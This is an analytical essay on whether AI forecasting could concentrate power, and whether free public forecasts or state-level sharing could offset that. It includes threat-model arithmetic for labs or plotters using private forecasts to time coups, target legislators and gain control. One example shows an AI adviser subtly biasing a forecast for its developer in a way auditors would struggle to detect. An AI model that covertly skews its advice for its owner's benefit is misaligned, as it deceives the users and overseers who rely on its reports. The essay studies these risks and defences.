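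In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs use the term "asymmetric software access" for when only one or a few actors can use the most advanced AI. This can develop gradually as a lab or country builds up a lead, rapidly through an intelligence explosion, or instantly if someone hacks or seizes the systems. A private AI forecaster is a minor example. Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power extreme only if it also disempowers most people and nobody can reverse it. A hedge fund that beat the market for ten years would not meet either condition.

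Companies can have good reasons to give some people access before others. In a draft announcement quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic planned to first release a model with strong hacking abilities to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. That is probably safer than releasing it to everyone at once, but it lets a private company decide who gets a head start.

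### What forecasting would add

In a later 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar imagined organisations with superior AI gaining control more through political deals and influence over public opinion than through robot armies. They would understand events better and make better strategic moves. Forecasts could help them do this.

Superior forecasting could help a small group choose when to act. Someone who tries to take over a company or a government may get only one chance. Suppose the attempt has a 40% chance of success in a good month and a 5% chance in a bad one, and one month in ten is good. A person who picks a month at random succeeds 8.5% of the time. If a forecaster labels months correctly 80% of the time, waiting for a month labeled good raises the chance of success to about 16%. Perfect foresight about which months are good raises it to 40% at most, because success in a good month still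 depends on money, supporters and the strength of the opposition.

Forecasts could also show who is likely to resist. Suppose a lab wants to defeat a bill in a legislature of 100 members and needs 51 votes against it. Forty-five members already oppose the bill, 40 firmly support it, and 15 are undecided. Eight of the undecided members could be persuaded, but the lab doesn't know which, and it has time to lobby only eight people. If it chooses eight undecided members at random, it has about a 10% chance of winning over the six it needs. If forecasts identify the eight who could be persuaded, it wins. But if only five could be persuaded, it would lose even with perfect forecasts.

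A lab could use forecasts to buy undervalued assets that give it control as well as profit. A few companies already control the obvious ones. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. An investor who foresaw this ten years ago could have bought shares in these companies cheaply, but today's prices reflect it. The lab would have to identify the next bottleneck, perhaps the supply of electricity or a particular mineral, before other investors did. Even then, competition authorities could stop it from buying the entire supply.

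Early warning of regulation is probably worth less, because most legislatures work slowly and in public, and large companies already pay lobbyists to follow them. A company that foresees a law a year in advance can still lobby while the draft is vague or finish a project before the law takes effect. A better forecast would help more with a sudden executive order or a secret investigation.

### From private forecasts to political power

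A lab that kept its best forecaster to itself would have to get through several steps before its forecasts gave it political power.

| Step | What better forecasts add | What else the lab needs |
|---|---|---|
| Make money | Finding mispriced shares and companies | Capital and people willing to trade |
| Buy influence | Picking the right officials and the right moment | Officials who will listen |
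| Weaken regulation | Seeing proposals early | Enough votes |
| Make the government dependent on its AI | Anticipating what agencies will want | A better product than its rivals' |
| Overrule the government | Predicting who will resist | People or machines that will obey |

Companies already manage the first three steps without AI forecasters, and some big suppliers have managed the fourth. The last step is the weakest, because correctly predicting that a general will refuse an order doesn't enable a lab to make the general obey.

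Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first four steps has a 50% chance of success and the last has a 1% chance. The whole plan then has a 1 in 1,600 chance of succeeding. If better forecasts raised each of the first four chances to 70%, the plan's chance would roughly quadruple to about 1 in 400, which is still small. If the lab instead controlled an automated army that raised the last step's chance to 50%, the plan would have a 1 in 32 chance without any help from forecasts.

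The lab could try to bypass politics and become richer than everyone else. Hadshar calls this "outgrowing the world" and notes that an actor would probably need more than half of the world's economic output to start with. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in about 0.6% of world output. Trading profits are unlikely to close that gap, because a forecaster runs out of people to bet against. In Hadshar's account, a company reaches that scale by selling AI labour. The world spends about $50 trillion a year on human labour, far more than anyone could win on prediction markets.

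### Advice from models that nobody else can use

If models one day give better strategic advice than any human, their developers will have that advice to themselves until they release the model or rivals catch up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed a similar danger in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he called an AI that advises its owner on geopolitical strategy a "virtual Bismarck". UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* rates this 7.5 on an informal scale of how frightening outcomes are, below a "corporate state" at 9.

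A footnote to *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* passes on a suggestion that AI companies are already making strategic decisions based on advice from unreleased models. This is hearsay from an unnamed reviewer, whom Alexander describes as having "minimal inside information but generally good judgment", and the footnote gives no example of such a decision.

There seems to be no firmer public evidence. The unreleased models that Mills reported on in November give the labs the opportunity to use them this way, but their existence isn't evidence that executives do. Amodei has called AI models tools of "global and national strategic consequence", but the main example was their ability to find security flaws, which is different from advising a company on strategy.

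A weak version of the claim, that AI company staff ask chatbots for business advice, is almost certainly true, since people in all kinds of companies do. The stronger version is that a lab has changed an important decision, such as when to release a model or how to deal with a regulator, because an internal model gave it better advice than outsiders could get. Only the lab's own records could show that, and even they might not show whether the advice was good.

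Some people who study AI risk would welcome this use. Few executives or presidents want to start a war or lose control of an AI system. If they cause a disaster, it will probably be by mistake, and accurate forecasts could prevent some mistakes. A lab might delay its next model if it learned that the model had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. These researchers would also want governments and opposition parties to get equally good advice at about the same time, so that each could check the others.

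This argument is much weaker if the person receiving the advice wants to take power. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, assumes that the chief executive is hungry for power and leaves readers to judge how doubtful that is.

Even then, accurate forecasts could make a successful plot more or less likely. Suppose 100 people are tempted to seize power. Ninety have a 5% chance of success and ten have a 50% chance, but none of them knows which group they are in. If they are reckless, all 100 try without a forecast, and between nine and ten succeed on average. With perfect forecasts of their own chances, only the ten with a 50% chance try, and on average five succeed. But if the 100 are cautious and won't act on odds below 30%, nobody tries without a forecast. With forecasts, ten try and on average five succeed.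 Better forecasts had the same effects in the bargaining example, where they restrained a reckless government and emboldened a cautious one.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The forecasts discussed so far have been secret, but the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz is more concerned about predictions that their makers share with others. *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), a review of her book *Prophecy* (2026) in The Philosopher, quotes her main lesson: "Predictions are often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge."

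In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, Véliz tells a story about King Louis XI of France, who planned to have his astrologer thrown out of a window. The king first asked how long the astrologer would live. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, and Louis spared him. The prediction saved the astrologer because the king believed it, even though it contained no knowledge of the future.

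A forecast about people can change what they do, which can help the forecast come true or prove it wrong. Researchers call such forecasts "performative". Véliz gives the example of Muhammad Ali, who predicted an easy win over Joe Frazier in 1971. By Véliz's account, the prediction made Frazier fight harder, and Frazier won.

When forecasts are self-fulfilling, a forecaster can influence the outcome by choosing which forecast to announce. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its customers leave their money in and a 90% chance if they rush to withdraw it. They will rush if a forecaster they trust announces a risk above 50%. Announcing 5% would make the risk 5%, and announcing 90% would make it 90%, so either forecast would be accurate. Their expected Brier scores, 0.0475 and 0.09, are both very good. A high place on a leaderboard therefore wouldn't show that the forecaster had only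 predicted the bank's risk rather than influenced it.

There may be no accurate number to publish when a forecast is self-defeating. Suppose an attack on a parliament has a 40% chance if police don't guard the building and a 5% chance if they do, and the police will guard it only if the public forecast is above 20%. Any forecast above 20% then reduces the risk to 5%, and any other forecast leaves it at 40%. The forecaster can protect the parliament by announcing 40%, but will then seem to have exaggerated.

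A lab could gain influence by acting on accurate forecasts that it keeps secret, or by becoming the forecaster that everyone else trusts. The second may be more dangerous, because the lab could then publish forecasts that differ from its private ones.

In Hadshar's fictional scenario, a US president in the 2030s proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. A government council that depends on one company's AI produces economic models that forecast collapse and Chinese dominance if the merger fails, and the president's proposal is quietly dropped. The company gets its way because officials rely on its forecasts, accurate or not.

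Such a bias could be hard to detect. Suppose an AI adviser gives unbiased forecasts on 49 questions out of 50. On the remaining one, which affects its developer's profits, its forecast is 35% when the true probability is 25%. This adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score on that question, but only 0.0002 to the average across all 50. An auditor would need about 75 resolved questions of the affected kind, or roughly 3,750 forecasts in all, to have a reasonable chance of noticing the bias. The auditor would also have to guess which kind of question to examine. Comparing the adviser's forecasts with those of a rival company's AI would be quicker, if the rival's AI didn't share the bias.

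People who bet on an event may also be tempted to change its outcome or the record of it. Véliz reports that strangers threatened a journalist to make him alter his account of a missile strike so they would win a $900,000 bet on a prediction market. A lab that had bet heavily on its own forecasts would face a similar temptation and have far more influence than a few gamblers.

Véliz goes too far in arguing that predictions about people become more accurate because someone is determining what those people will do. Nobody suggests that Preseen's AI influenced the voters when it forecast an Ethiopian election, and AI forecasters improved on hundreds of similar questions in 2026 without controlling the events. A more defensible claim, from a passage quoted on the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped, is that companies that want to predict people's lives have a reason to watch them, and that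 this gives the companies control. That applies better to an insurer or employer with files on millions of people than to a system that forecasts interest rates.

Véliz advises readers to ignore prophets and lose interest in worldly power. Martin Cohen objects in his review for The Philosopher that people who try to protect civilians from bombing or wildlife from extinction need both forecasts and power. If they gave up forecasting, they would leave it to the governments and companies they are trying to influence.

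### Force, money, law and organisation

Véliz's own examples suggest that other kinds of power matter more than foresight. A jailer can predict where a prisoner will be tomorrow because the door is locked. Astrologers served kings and emperors, who could kill them. According to Ethics Unwrapped, *Prophecy* reports that the Roman emperor Tiberius had court astrologers thrown off cliffs when their predictions failed.

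Taking over a state can require little force. Hadshar notes that 60 troops removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Small groups can succeed because each commander wants to be on the winning side. If the plotters convince the rest of the army that they have already won, nobody resists. When they announce on the radio that the government has fallen, they are making a performative forecast, one that can come true because people believe it. An AI might help them judge who will believe it. They still need some soldiers, and they need foreign powers not to intervene. Hadshar also lists a coup in Gabon in the early 1960s, in which 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba, but French troops restored him within days.

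Hadshar acknowledges that coups like these almost never happen in mature democracies. The interviewer at 80,000 Hours also pointed out that armies buy new technology slowly and that even the richest people can't simply decide national policy. Hadshar replied that slow buying is not reassuring, because an army with little practice at vetting AI might rush to adopt it during a crisis. Military projects can move quickly under pressure, as the Manhattan Project did when it took only four or five years.

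Hadshar compared wealth from AI with wealth from oil. Norway has remained a democracy while getting about 30% of its government revenue from oil. The figure is about 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, which are not democracies. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions are strong or because it depends less on oil. If the second explanation is right, even a strong democracy could be in danger once most of its revenue came from AI companies. But the companies' power over the government would then come from the taxes they paid, so they would have it even if their forecasts were no better than anyone else's.

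A leader also needs an organisation. Stead and Hobbs point out that presidents have depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, and company heads have depended on boards and executives, any of whom could turn against them. AI could weaken this check by doing these people's jobs. If a forecast warns a chief executive that the board will vote to dismiss them, they have time to bargain with its members, but the board can still vote them out.

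People plotting to take power would also have to trust the AI's advice. Hadshar notes that they might be reluctant to use an AI that could have its own goals and act against them. They would struggle to check its advice beforehand, because coups, like international crises, are too rare to test a forecaster on.

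## Could accurate machine forecasts be supplied as a public good?

If a few firms and labs own the best AI forecasters, a government or charity could reduce their advantage by publishing forecasts of similar quality for free. Publishing an existing forecast costs almost nothing. The harder problems are deciding who should pay for the forecasts and which questions to answer, and giving people reason to trust the results. Some advantages would remain because they come from private information rather than better forecasting.

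### Published forecasts and forecasts on request

Suppose a website forecasts a 30% chance that a strike will close a port next month. A shipper who reads the forecast doesn't use it up, and the site's owner can't easily stop readers from passing it on, so it is a public good. Markets tend to undersupply public goods. If the forecast costs $8 to make and is worth 10 cents to each of 1,000 small shippers, it is worth $100 in total, but no single shipper would pay $8 for it.

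A forecast made on request is a private good. Someone who wants to know whether their own cargo will arrive by Friday is asking a new question, and the computing power used to answer it can't be used for anyone else's at the same time. The provider can also refuse to answer until the customer pays. A market can supply this kind of forecast without help, because a shipper who values the answer at $50 will pay $8 for it.

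The cost of a free service depends on whether it publishes a shared set of forecasts or answers each person's questions. The better bot makers in Metaculus's autumn tournament spent about $1.40 per question. At that price, publishing 10,000 forecasts and updating them weekly would cost about $730,000 a year in computing. Answering one question a day for each of 10 million people would cost about $5.1 billion a year.

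A provider could make its forecasts a public good by publishing every answer, so that the first person to ask would pay and everyone else could read it for free. But people would then have a reason to wait for someone else to ask. A company planning a takeover also wouldn't want its question published.

### What is free now, and what is missing

Many forecasts are already free. Metaculus lists more than 24,000 questions and 3.89 million predictions from over twelve years, though it also sells organisations the services of its professional forecasters, tournaments, and private versions of its platform. Anyone can read prediction market prices, which in busy markets have been at least as accurate as AI forecasts. Harford reports that AI systems forecast interest rate decisions as well as the market does, so a free AI forecast of these would add little. ForecastBench also publishes its data,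 which Abaluck (2026) used in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* to closely reproduce the scores of 68 models.

People can also ask an ordinary chatbot, which by Alexander's estimate is about six months behind the specialised systems. Astral Codex Ten suggests telling the chatbot to think like a superforecaster and to rewrite the question if it isn't precise enough. In July, FutureSearch gave new users $20 of free credit, which was supposed to cover about four questions but would have covered only two like the $8 one about respiratory infections. Preseen had a waiting list.

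The main gap in public forecasts is in specific questions. In 2026, Metaculus asked whether a wild animal in the contiguous United States would catch New World screwworm, a fly larva that eats living flesh, before 2027. The 115 forecasters put the chance at 70%. A question about how many animals would catch it nationwide had only five forecasters. A Texas rancher would want to know the risk in one county, and whether moving the herd would reduce it. The rancher could ask a chatbot, but nobody has published a record of chatbots' accuracy on such questions.

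Prediction markets don't fill this gap. Alexander complains that they cover only a small sample of general-interest questions and that people exploit the wording of the rules that decide who gets paid. A market price is the probability that a contract will pay out, which can differ from the probability of the event a reader has in mind.

### The Center for AI Safety's bot

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, tried to supply free forecasts on request in September 2024. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) announced the bot, FiveThirtyNine, in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A user typed in a question, and within seconds the bot searched for news and opinion articles, listed and weighed reasons for and against, adjusted for the news media's preference for bad and sensational stories, and gave a probability.

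Phan and colleagues compared the idea to Wikipedia and to Community Notes, which lets X users add context to misleading posts. They hoped that AI forecasters would act as a "neutral intelligent third party" and moderate people who push extreme positions. News sites and social media could display the probabilities next to related stories. For example, an article about SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety, could show the chance that the governor would sign it.

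The team called the bot superhuman because it had matched the Metaculus crowd on 177 questions, with an accuracy of 87.7% against the crowd's 87.0%. The bot's margin of error was 1.4 points, so even on these figures it hadn't clearly beaten the crowd. *AI forecasting in 2026* adds that the bot's Brier score was 0.0999 before a calibration correction and 0.0934 after it. The crowd's forecasts scored 0.0952 without a correction, so the bot did better only when its forecasts were corrected and the crowd's weren't.

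The larger problem was that the outcomes of all 177 questions were already known. The team relied on a search engine's date filter to hide later news from the bot. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the announcement's version on the forum LessWrong, tried the filter and immediately found an article dated 2022 with an update from April 2024. The researcher Danny Halawi then ran the bot's code on 324 questions that had opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195, far worse than the crowd's 0.141.

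Halawi's test was informal, and one commenter wanted it repeated before trusting it. But users soon found other mistakes. The bot gave a 35% chance that Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2030 and a 30% chance that it would before 2040. These forecasts are inconsistent, since anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040. FutureSearch, which was developing a rival forecaster, argued in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* that such systems often drew on poor sources and skipped simple calculations. Metaculus offered to pay the bot's computing costs if the team would enter it in a live tournament.

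In 2026 other bots matched professionals in tournaments where nobody knew the answers in advance. The technology for a free and accurate forecaster therefore now exists, about two years after the announcement. The episode also shows why the operators of a public service should demonstrate its accuracy on live questions before asking people to trust it.

### Newer proposals

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three tools. The main one, "ambient superforecasting", would make a good forecast as easy to get as a search result. If someone asked how good British AI would be in two years, the tool would turn this vague question into several with checkable answers. It would forecast each one, explain how the new questions might differ from what the user meant, and warn about subjects where its record was weak.

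Another tool would run hundreds of simulations of a possible future, with AI models playing the people and governments involved, and report which decisions made the most difference. Its results would be harder to check, because nobody can score a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and a bias in the model that determines what happens next would affect every simulation.

The last tool would analyse public evidence about what organisations are doing and why. If a company blamed a foreign state for a hack and its competitors blamed an insider, the tool would estimate the probability of each explanation. This work now takes so long that large organisations and intelligence agencies can do much more of it than everyone else.

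These tools would mostly produce forecasts on request. Forethought expects governments and companies to be the main users at first, because the tools may need a lot of time and computing power. The public would benefit indirectly, for example through news articles that used the tools. But if the first users kept the results to themselves, the tools could widen the gap they are meant to close.

Other supporters would rather publish fewer forecasts, on important questions such as whether an AI company's safety plan is likely to work. AI agents would divide the research among themselves and save their findings to use in later forecasts. They would also publish their sources, their assumptions and their failed searches for contrary evidence. Tournaments and markets give forecasters little reason to do this, because they reward accuracy and not explanation.

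These supporters want the forecasts to be prominent and hard to dispute. An executive who has staked their reputation on a plan may never ask a private AI whether the plan will fail. If a respected public forecast gave the plan a 70% chance of failing, journalists, employees and chatbots would keep bringing it up. The supporters seem right about this, but the forecast would be easier to dispute than they hope. A list of sources can show how an AI arrived at 70% without showing that 70% is correct, and the most important questions are often too unusual for the AI's track record to settle whether it is.

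Abaluck proposes a forecasting service for regulators. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasters, built on models from different developers, with read-only access to every leading lab's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate the risk of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. For example, they might estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a future model without certain safeguards. If the estimated risk exceeded a threshold, the lab would have to pause until the risk fell.

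This plan would give a public body some of the labs' private information. The AI forecasters would run on secure computers and release only their probabilities, with sealed explanations for the regulator. A government could publish the probabilities without exposing anyone's code. However, nobody yet knows whether AI can forecast such disasters accurately. Abaluck would test the AI forecasters on more frequent events, such as model release dates and minor security incidents, and also use human superforecasters until the AI matched them. Success on release dates would be encouraging but wouldn't prove that a 2% estimate of a catastrophe was right.

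### Could public forecasts prevent a power grab?

People who try to take power often depend on others misunderstanding what they are doing. Suppose 54 members of a 100-seat parliament plan to vote for a bill that gives the president emergency powers. Twelve of them support it only because the president has promised to give up the powers after six months. If a trusted public forecast puts the chance that the president will keep this promise at 20%, and four of the twelve change their minds, the bill gets only 50 votes and fails.

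Public forecasts could also help people coordinate. Officials tend to join a coup only if they expect it to succeed. If they had all seen a forecast that it would fail, and knew the others had seen it too, each would have less reason to join. Forethought also argues that when many people have similar analyses, it is harder to manipulate them or exploit their ignorance.

Public forecasts would not always prevent a power grab. A president with a loyal army can ignore parliament, and a company that expects to profit from a power grab may knowingly help. Anyone planning to take power would also have a reason to discredit or capture the public forecaster first. Forecasts would help most while courts, voters and legislators could still stop the plan.

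### Who would pay and who would choose the questions?

Each likely source of money has its own drawback.

| Who pays | Why they might | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Charities | Public benefit | Funders may prefer questions about their own causes |
| Governments | Better policy and early warning | Officials may suppress embarrassing forecasts |
| AI companies | More useful chatbots | Bias on questions that affect their profits |
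| Traders | Profit from wrong prices | Little interest in questions that few people bet on |

A charity could also subsidize prediction markets to attract traders. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* describes a hypothetical plan to put 100 questions about the future of AI on Polymarket, each with $1 million of liquidity (money for others to trade against). The sponsor would need $100 million up front, enough to buy about 71 million AI forecasts at $1.40 each, though it would get back whatever it didn't lose to better-informed traders. But market prices come from people with money at stake, which may convince readers who distrust a single AI.

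Whoever pays will probably influence the choice of questions. Most trading on Kalshi is in sports because that is what customers want to bet on. A public service could instead reserve some questions for popular requests, some for local governments and some for an independent panel. AI can suggest thousands more, but somebody still has to decide which matter. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* argues that forecasting answers questions well but does little to show people what to focus on. Vivid scenarios may do that better, and forecasters could then estimate how likely each part is.

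### Checking the record

A provider can make its record look better by hiding its failures. Suppose it makes 100 forecasts with an average Brier score of 0.12, and the ten worst score 0.64 each. If it removes those ten, the average of the other 90 is 0.062, and a mediocre forecaster looks excellent. To prevent this, the provider should date every forecast and publish it before the outcome is known, and somebody else should keep a copy and judge the outcomes. Human forecasters should also answer some of the same questions at the same time.

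Readers also need separate scores for different subjects. A system could earn a good average mostly from share prices and weather records while forecasting wars poorly. Forethought recommends publishing where a system does well and where it does badly, partly because people may trust it too much. These scores can still mislead if reviewers pick the winner afterwards, since the top system in any month may just have been lucky. Abaluck dealt with this by using earlier results to predict which model would do best, then measuring how that model did in the next round.

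### Would public forecasts help aggressors?

Aggressors can use public forecasts too. Suppose a government will invade its neighbour if it thinks the chance of foreign intervention is below 25%. It guesses 40%, so it holds back. If it then believes a public forecast of 15%, it will invade.

However, the neighbour and its allies can also read the forecast. If an ally responds by sending troops, the chance of intervention may rise to 50% and deter the attack. This works only if the ally is willing to act and has time to do so. Even without publication, the aggressor could have bought a similar forecast for a few dollars or built its own AI forecaster, so it probably learns less from the published forecast than a small neighbour with no such system does.

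A public provider should refuse to answer questions when the answers would help attackers much more than defenders, such as where a dissident will be next Tuesday or which power stations would be easiest to disable. It might also delay some forecasts, since early news can stop people from insuring each other, as Hirshleifer showed, and a prediction that a bank will fail can cause it to fail. Forethought admits that its tools could help people scheme against the public. Its best guess is that the tools would do more good than harm, but it says people should revisit this judgement.

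### Bias and shared mistakes

A popular public forecaster could mislead all its users at once. Suppose 100 banks use independent forecasters, each with a 10% chance of missing the next financial crisis. On average, ten banks will miss it, and the other 90 may be strong enough to keep the system going. Sharing a single, equally accurate forecaster would be far more dangerous, because there would be a 10% chance that all 100 banks miss the crisis.

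A provider could also skew its forecasts deliberately. Forethought warns in another article that if people come to see the world mainly through AI systems, whoever controls those systems will gain a powerful new way to influence people. A company could also skew forecasts unintentionally, by training its model partly to increase profits without considering how that would affect the model's answers. People might keep trusting early tools even after better ones appeared, which would make the early tools' flaws hard to remove.

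Astral Codex Ten suggests letting AI forecasters with different owners bet against each other. If one company's AI predicts that a president will do well and another's predicts the opposite, people can see which wins money over time, or use the market price instead of relying on either. Because AI labour is cheap, hundreds of agents could bet on questions too obscure for human traders today.

Checking forecasts against market prices would work well against a bias that only one company had, but less well against a mistake that all the companies shared, because the market price would contain the same mistake. Many AI forecasters use the same few models and read the same news. Checking against human forecasters doesn't always help either, since top humans and AI systems have both underestimated AI progress year after year. A public service could reduce the danger by using models from several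 developers and publishing the range of their forecasts as well as the average. A bank should still keep enough capital to survive if all the forecasts are wrong.

### Would anyone listen?

Astral Codex Ten doubts that better forecasts would change policy much. Governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports, so adding a machine expert may make little difference. Many people with access to a chatbot still post false claims that they could have used it to check.

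Alexander had the same reaction. He asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. The movement he belongs to was putting a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that AI forecasters were probably not good at this kind of question. He may have been right, but anyone who dislikes a forecast can use the same excuse.

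Alexander gives some reasons to hope that people will come to trust AI forecasts. People who think it absurd for a person to give a candidate an 11% chance may accept such a precise figure from a machine. Because everyone can use the same well-known AI, it could also build a reputation in a way that anonymous superforecasters can't. AI forecasters might slowly earn public trust with several good calls, just as experts lost it after several bad mistakes. In November, Alexander still thought politicians would be hard to convince, but expected people who fund AI safety work to listen sooner.

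Some skilled forecasters are more sceptical. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, whose author was still ranked eighth on a forecasting platform two years after quitting it, calls on the effective altruism movement to stop funding the field. It argues that funders should start with a problem and look for the best solution, instead of starting with forecasts and looking for a use. Forecasting researchers reply that they have advised AI companies and government agencies but can't publish many of the details. That may be true, but without those details outsiders can't judge the benefits.

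A cheap forecasting service could be worthwhile even if few of its forecasts changed decisions. If only one in 1,000 did, then ten out of 10,000 forecasts would matter, and each would have to be worth $73,000 on average to cover the $730,000 computing bill. A forecast that persuaded a city to repair its flood pumps in time could easily be worth more than that, but one that changed a minor everyday decision would not. The service should ask officials which decisions they are about to make before it chooses its questions. Forethought adds that somebody inside the organisation using the forecasts has to be willing to risk their reputation on the new tool.

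People who rely too readily on machine forecasts may also lose the benefits of working through a question themselves. Harford compares a ready-made forecast to an essay written by AI, which spares the user the effort of thinking. Planning exercises are useful partly because they make experts and decision-makers think through a problem together. Harford also cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised. A website could keep some of this benefit by asking visitors for their own estimate before showing the AI's, as a commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming* suggested.

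### Which private advantages would remain?

Publishing accurate forecasts can remove an advantage that comes only from better forecasting. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a government raises a tariff trades at 50 cents, and a fund's private AI correctly puts the probability at 62%. If the fund buys a million contracts at that price, it can expect to make $120,000. If a trusted public service publishes the 62% forecast before the fund buys, the price rises to 62 cents and the expected profit disappears.

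If the service publishes an hour after the fund has bought, the fund can sell at the higher price and take its $120,000 immediately. A public service should therefore release its forecasts to everyone at the same time.

Private buyers will probably keep a somewhat better version, but the public one would still make the private one less valuable. If the public forecast is 58% and the price rises to 58 cents, the fund can expect only $40,000 from the same number of contracts. If the fund sizes its bets by Kelly's rule, cutting its edge from 12 points to 4 reduces its long-run growth rate by almost nine tenths. A free forecaster that is six months out of date can therefore be useful, provided that market prices don't already reflect all the information in its forecasts.

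Richer users would still gain more in absolute terms. If a public forecast warns of a port strike, a supermarket chain might save $2 million by ordering early, while a corner shop saves $2,000. But the chain could already afford its own forecasts, so the public one may make more difference to the shop. The gap between richer and poorer users could grow if forecasts kept improving with more computing power, which Forethought describes as a way for the rich to get richer. The evidence so far suggests that more computing power brings diminishing returns on any one question, though a rich user can ask many more questions.

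Publishing forecasts does much less to offset an advantage that comes from private information. Suppose an AI lab offers a hospital a five-year contract at a fixed $20 million a year. If a model that does the same work for half the price comes out after one year, the hospital will overpay by $10 million a year for the remaining four years, or $40 million in total. A public forecast puts the chance of such a release at 30%, so the hospital's expected loss is $12 million. The lab offers a $15 million discount, and the hospital signs because it expects to come out $3 million ahead.

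But the lab has already built the cheaper model and plans to release it next year, so the hospital will actually lose $25 million. The public forecast may have been the best that anyone could make from public evidence, and the hospital might even have been more cautious without it. Forethought argues more generally that people with private information will keep a big advantage, and that facts are often hidden most effectively where they matter most. Better public analysis could also encourage organisations to reveal only the facts that suit them.

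The hospital can simply insist that its price fall whenever the lab sells an equivalent model for less, so that it doesn't need to know what the lab knows. It could also ask the lab directly and demand compensation if the answer turned out to be false. Contracts can't solve some cases, such as a lab concealing a dangerous model. The public would then need inspectors with access to the lab's records, and a better forecaster outside the lab would be a poor substitute.

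## Could all states be given equal access to forecasts?

Equal epistemic access would mean that every state could get forecasts as good as any other state's on the questions that matter to it. A rich country's public forecasts may do little for a poor country if they don't cover the poor country's problems. Governments have exchanged weather data since the nineteenth century, but a French plan in 1978 to share information from spy satellites was never carried out. These cases suggest that states could share forecasts of common dangers, such as epidemics, but would keep their best forecasts about each other secret.

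### The case for equal access

Unequal access to forecasts can make a negotiation unfair even when nobody lies. Suppose a poor country is selling a rich one the right to fish in its waters for 20 years. The rights are worth $10 million a year now. The rich country's AI correctly forecasts that they will be worth $20 million a year from the sixth year, because warmer seas will bring more fish. The rights are therefore worth $350 million over the 20 years, but the poor country might accept $200 million if it knows only today's value. If both sides had the forecast, they would bargain over the other $150 million too.

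UN Secretary-General António Guterres has a broader version of this worry. In September, the Turkish news agency Anadolu (2026) reported his warning that a few companies in a few countries hold most of the power over AI, and that this concentration will deepen inequalities, from income to security and sovereignty. In November he called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

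Shared forecasts might also prevent wars that start by mistake. One supporter of the French satellite plan argued that in a crisis, a power expects the worst of its enemy, may misread its own satellite data, and could start a war as a result. The supporter argued that an independent system would provide a calmer second assessment. *Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987) credits this argument to Australia, though it seems to have come from Austria.

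Suppose two rivals each have a warning system with a 5% chance of wrongly reporting an attack during a crisis. The chance that at least one of them gets a false alarm is almost 10%. If both agree to act only when a shared system also reports an attack, and that system has its own independent 5% error rate, the chance that either acts on a false alarm falls to about 0.5%. But if each system detects 90% of real attacks, requiring two systems to agree lowers a state's chance of detecting an attack from 90% to 81%. The shared system would help less if it tended to make the same mistakes as the national ones.

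If an independent body sent every state the same forecast at the same time, states would also find it easier to believe than one that a rival chose to reveal.

### Why states might refuse

If the government with the best forecaster shared it, that government would lose its advantage and might also reveal secrets. Suppose a shared forecast of an invasion jumps from 10% to 80% overnight, with nothing new in the press. The government planning the invasion would suspect that someone had intercepted its orders and would change its codes. States could avoid this by giving the shared system only public data, but states with spies would still have better forecasts than everyone else.

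Sharing could also expose weak states. Suppose a forecast reveals that a small country will run out of fuel in 20 days. Its ministers already knew this, but a neighbour that controls the pipeline learns that it can demand a higher price. As the bargaining examples showed, a weak state can sometimes get better terms because its rival doesn't know how weak it is. Spain raised a similar concern about the French plan. In a reply that the United Nations published in 1979, it asked for rules to stop members from using the agency's information to endanger another country.

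Most small states that replied still liked the plan. Dorn counts 38 replies, and only Cuba and the United States disapproved. This suggests that many weaker governments expected to gain more from seeing others than they would lose from being seen. But satellites would have shown them the superpowers' missiles, while an AI forecaster might reveal more about a small country's debts or its government's chances of survival.

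### How weather services agreed to share

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency that counts 193 states and territories as members, inherited a tradition of free data exchange. In the 1980s, some governments began to run their weather services more like businesses, and services that had long cooperated started to compete and restrict their data. In *Origin, Impact and Aftermath of WMO Resolution 40*, Zillman (2019) recalls that the organisation was close to a "data war" by the early 1990s. Zillman, who later became WMO president, describes negotiators at the 1995 congress working late into the night for weeks and nearly running out of time.

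WMO members saved the system of sharing weather data by dividing the data into two classes. Under WMO's *Resolution 40 (Cg-XII)*, members "shall" share essential data with everyone, charging no more than the cost of copying and delivery. These data include readings every six hours from a network of ground stations, reports from ships and aircraft, and severe weather warnings. They also include what the main forecasting centres produce to meet their WMO obligations, so a poor country can use the results of computer models it could not afford to run.

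Members "should" also share additional data, but they may restrict its commercial resale abroad and cut off a weather service that breaks the conditions. The resolution recognises governments' right to choose how and how much they share. It discourages private companies from publicly issuing safety warnings without official permission, which reduces the risk that people hear conflicting advice about a storm.

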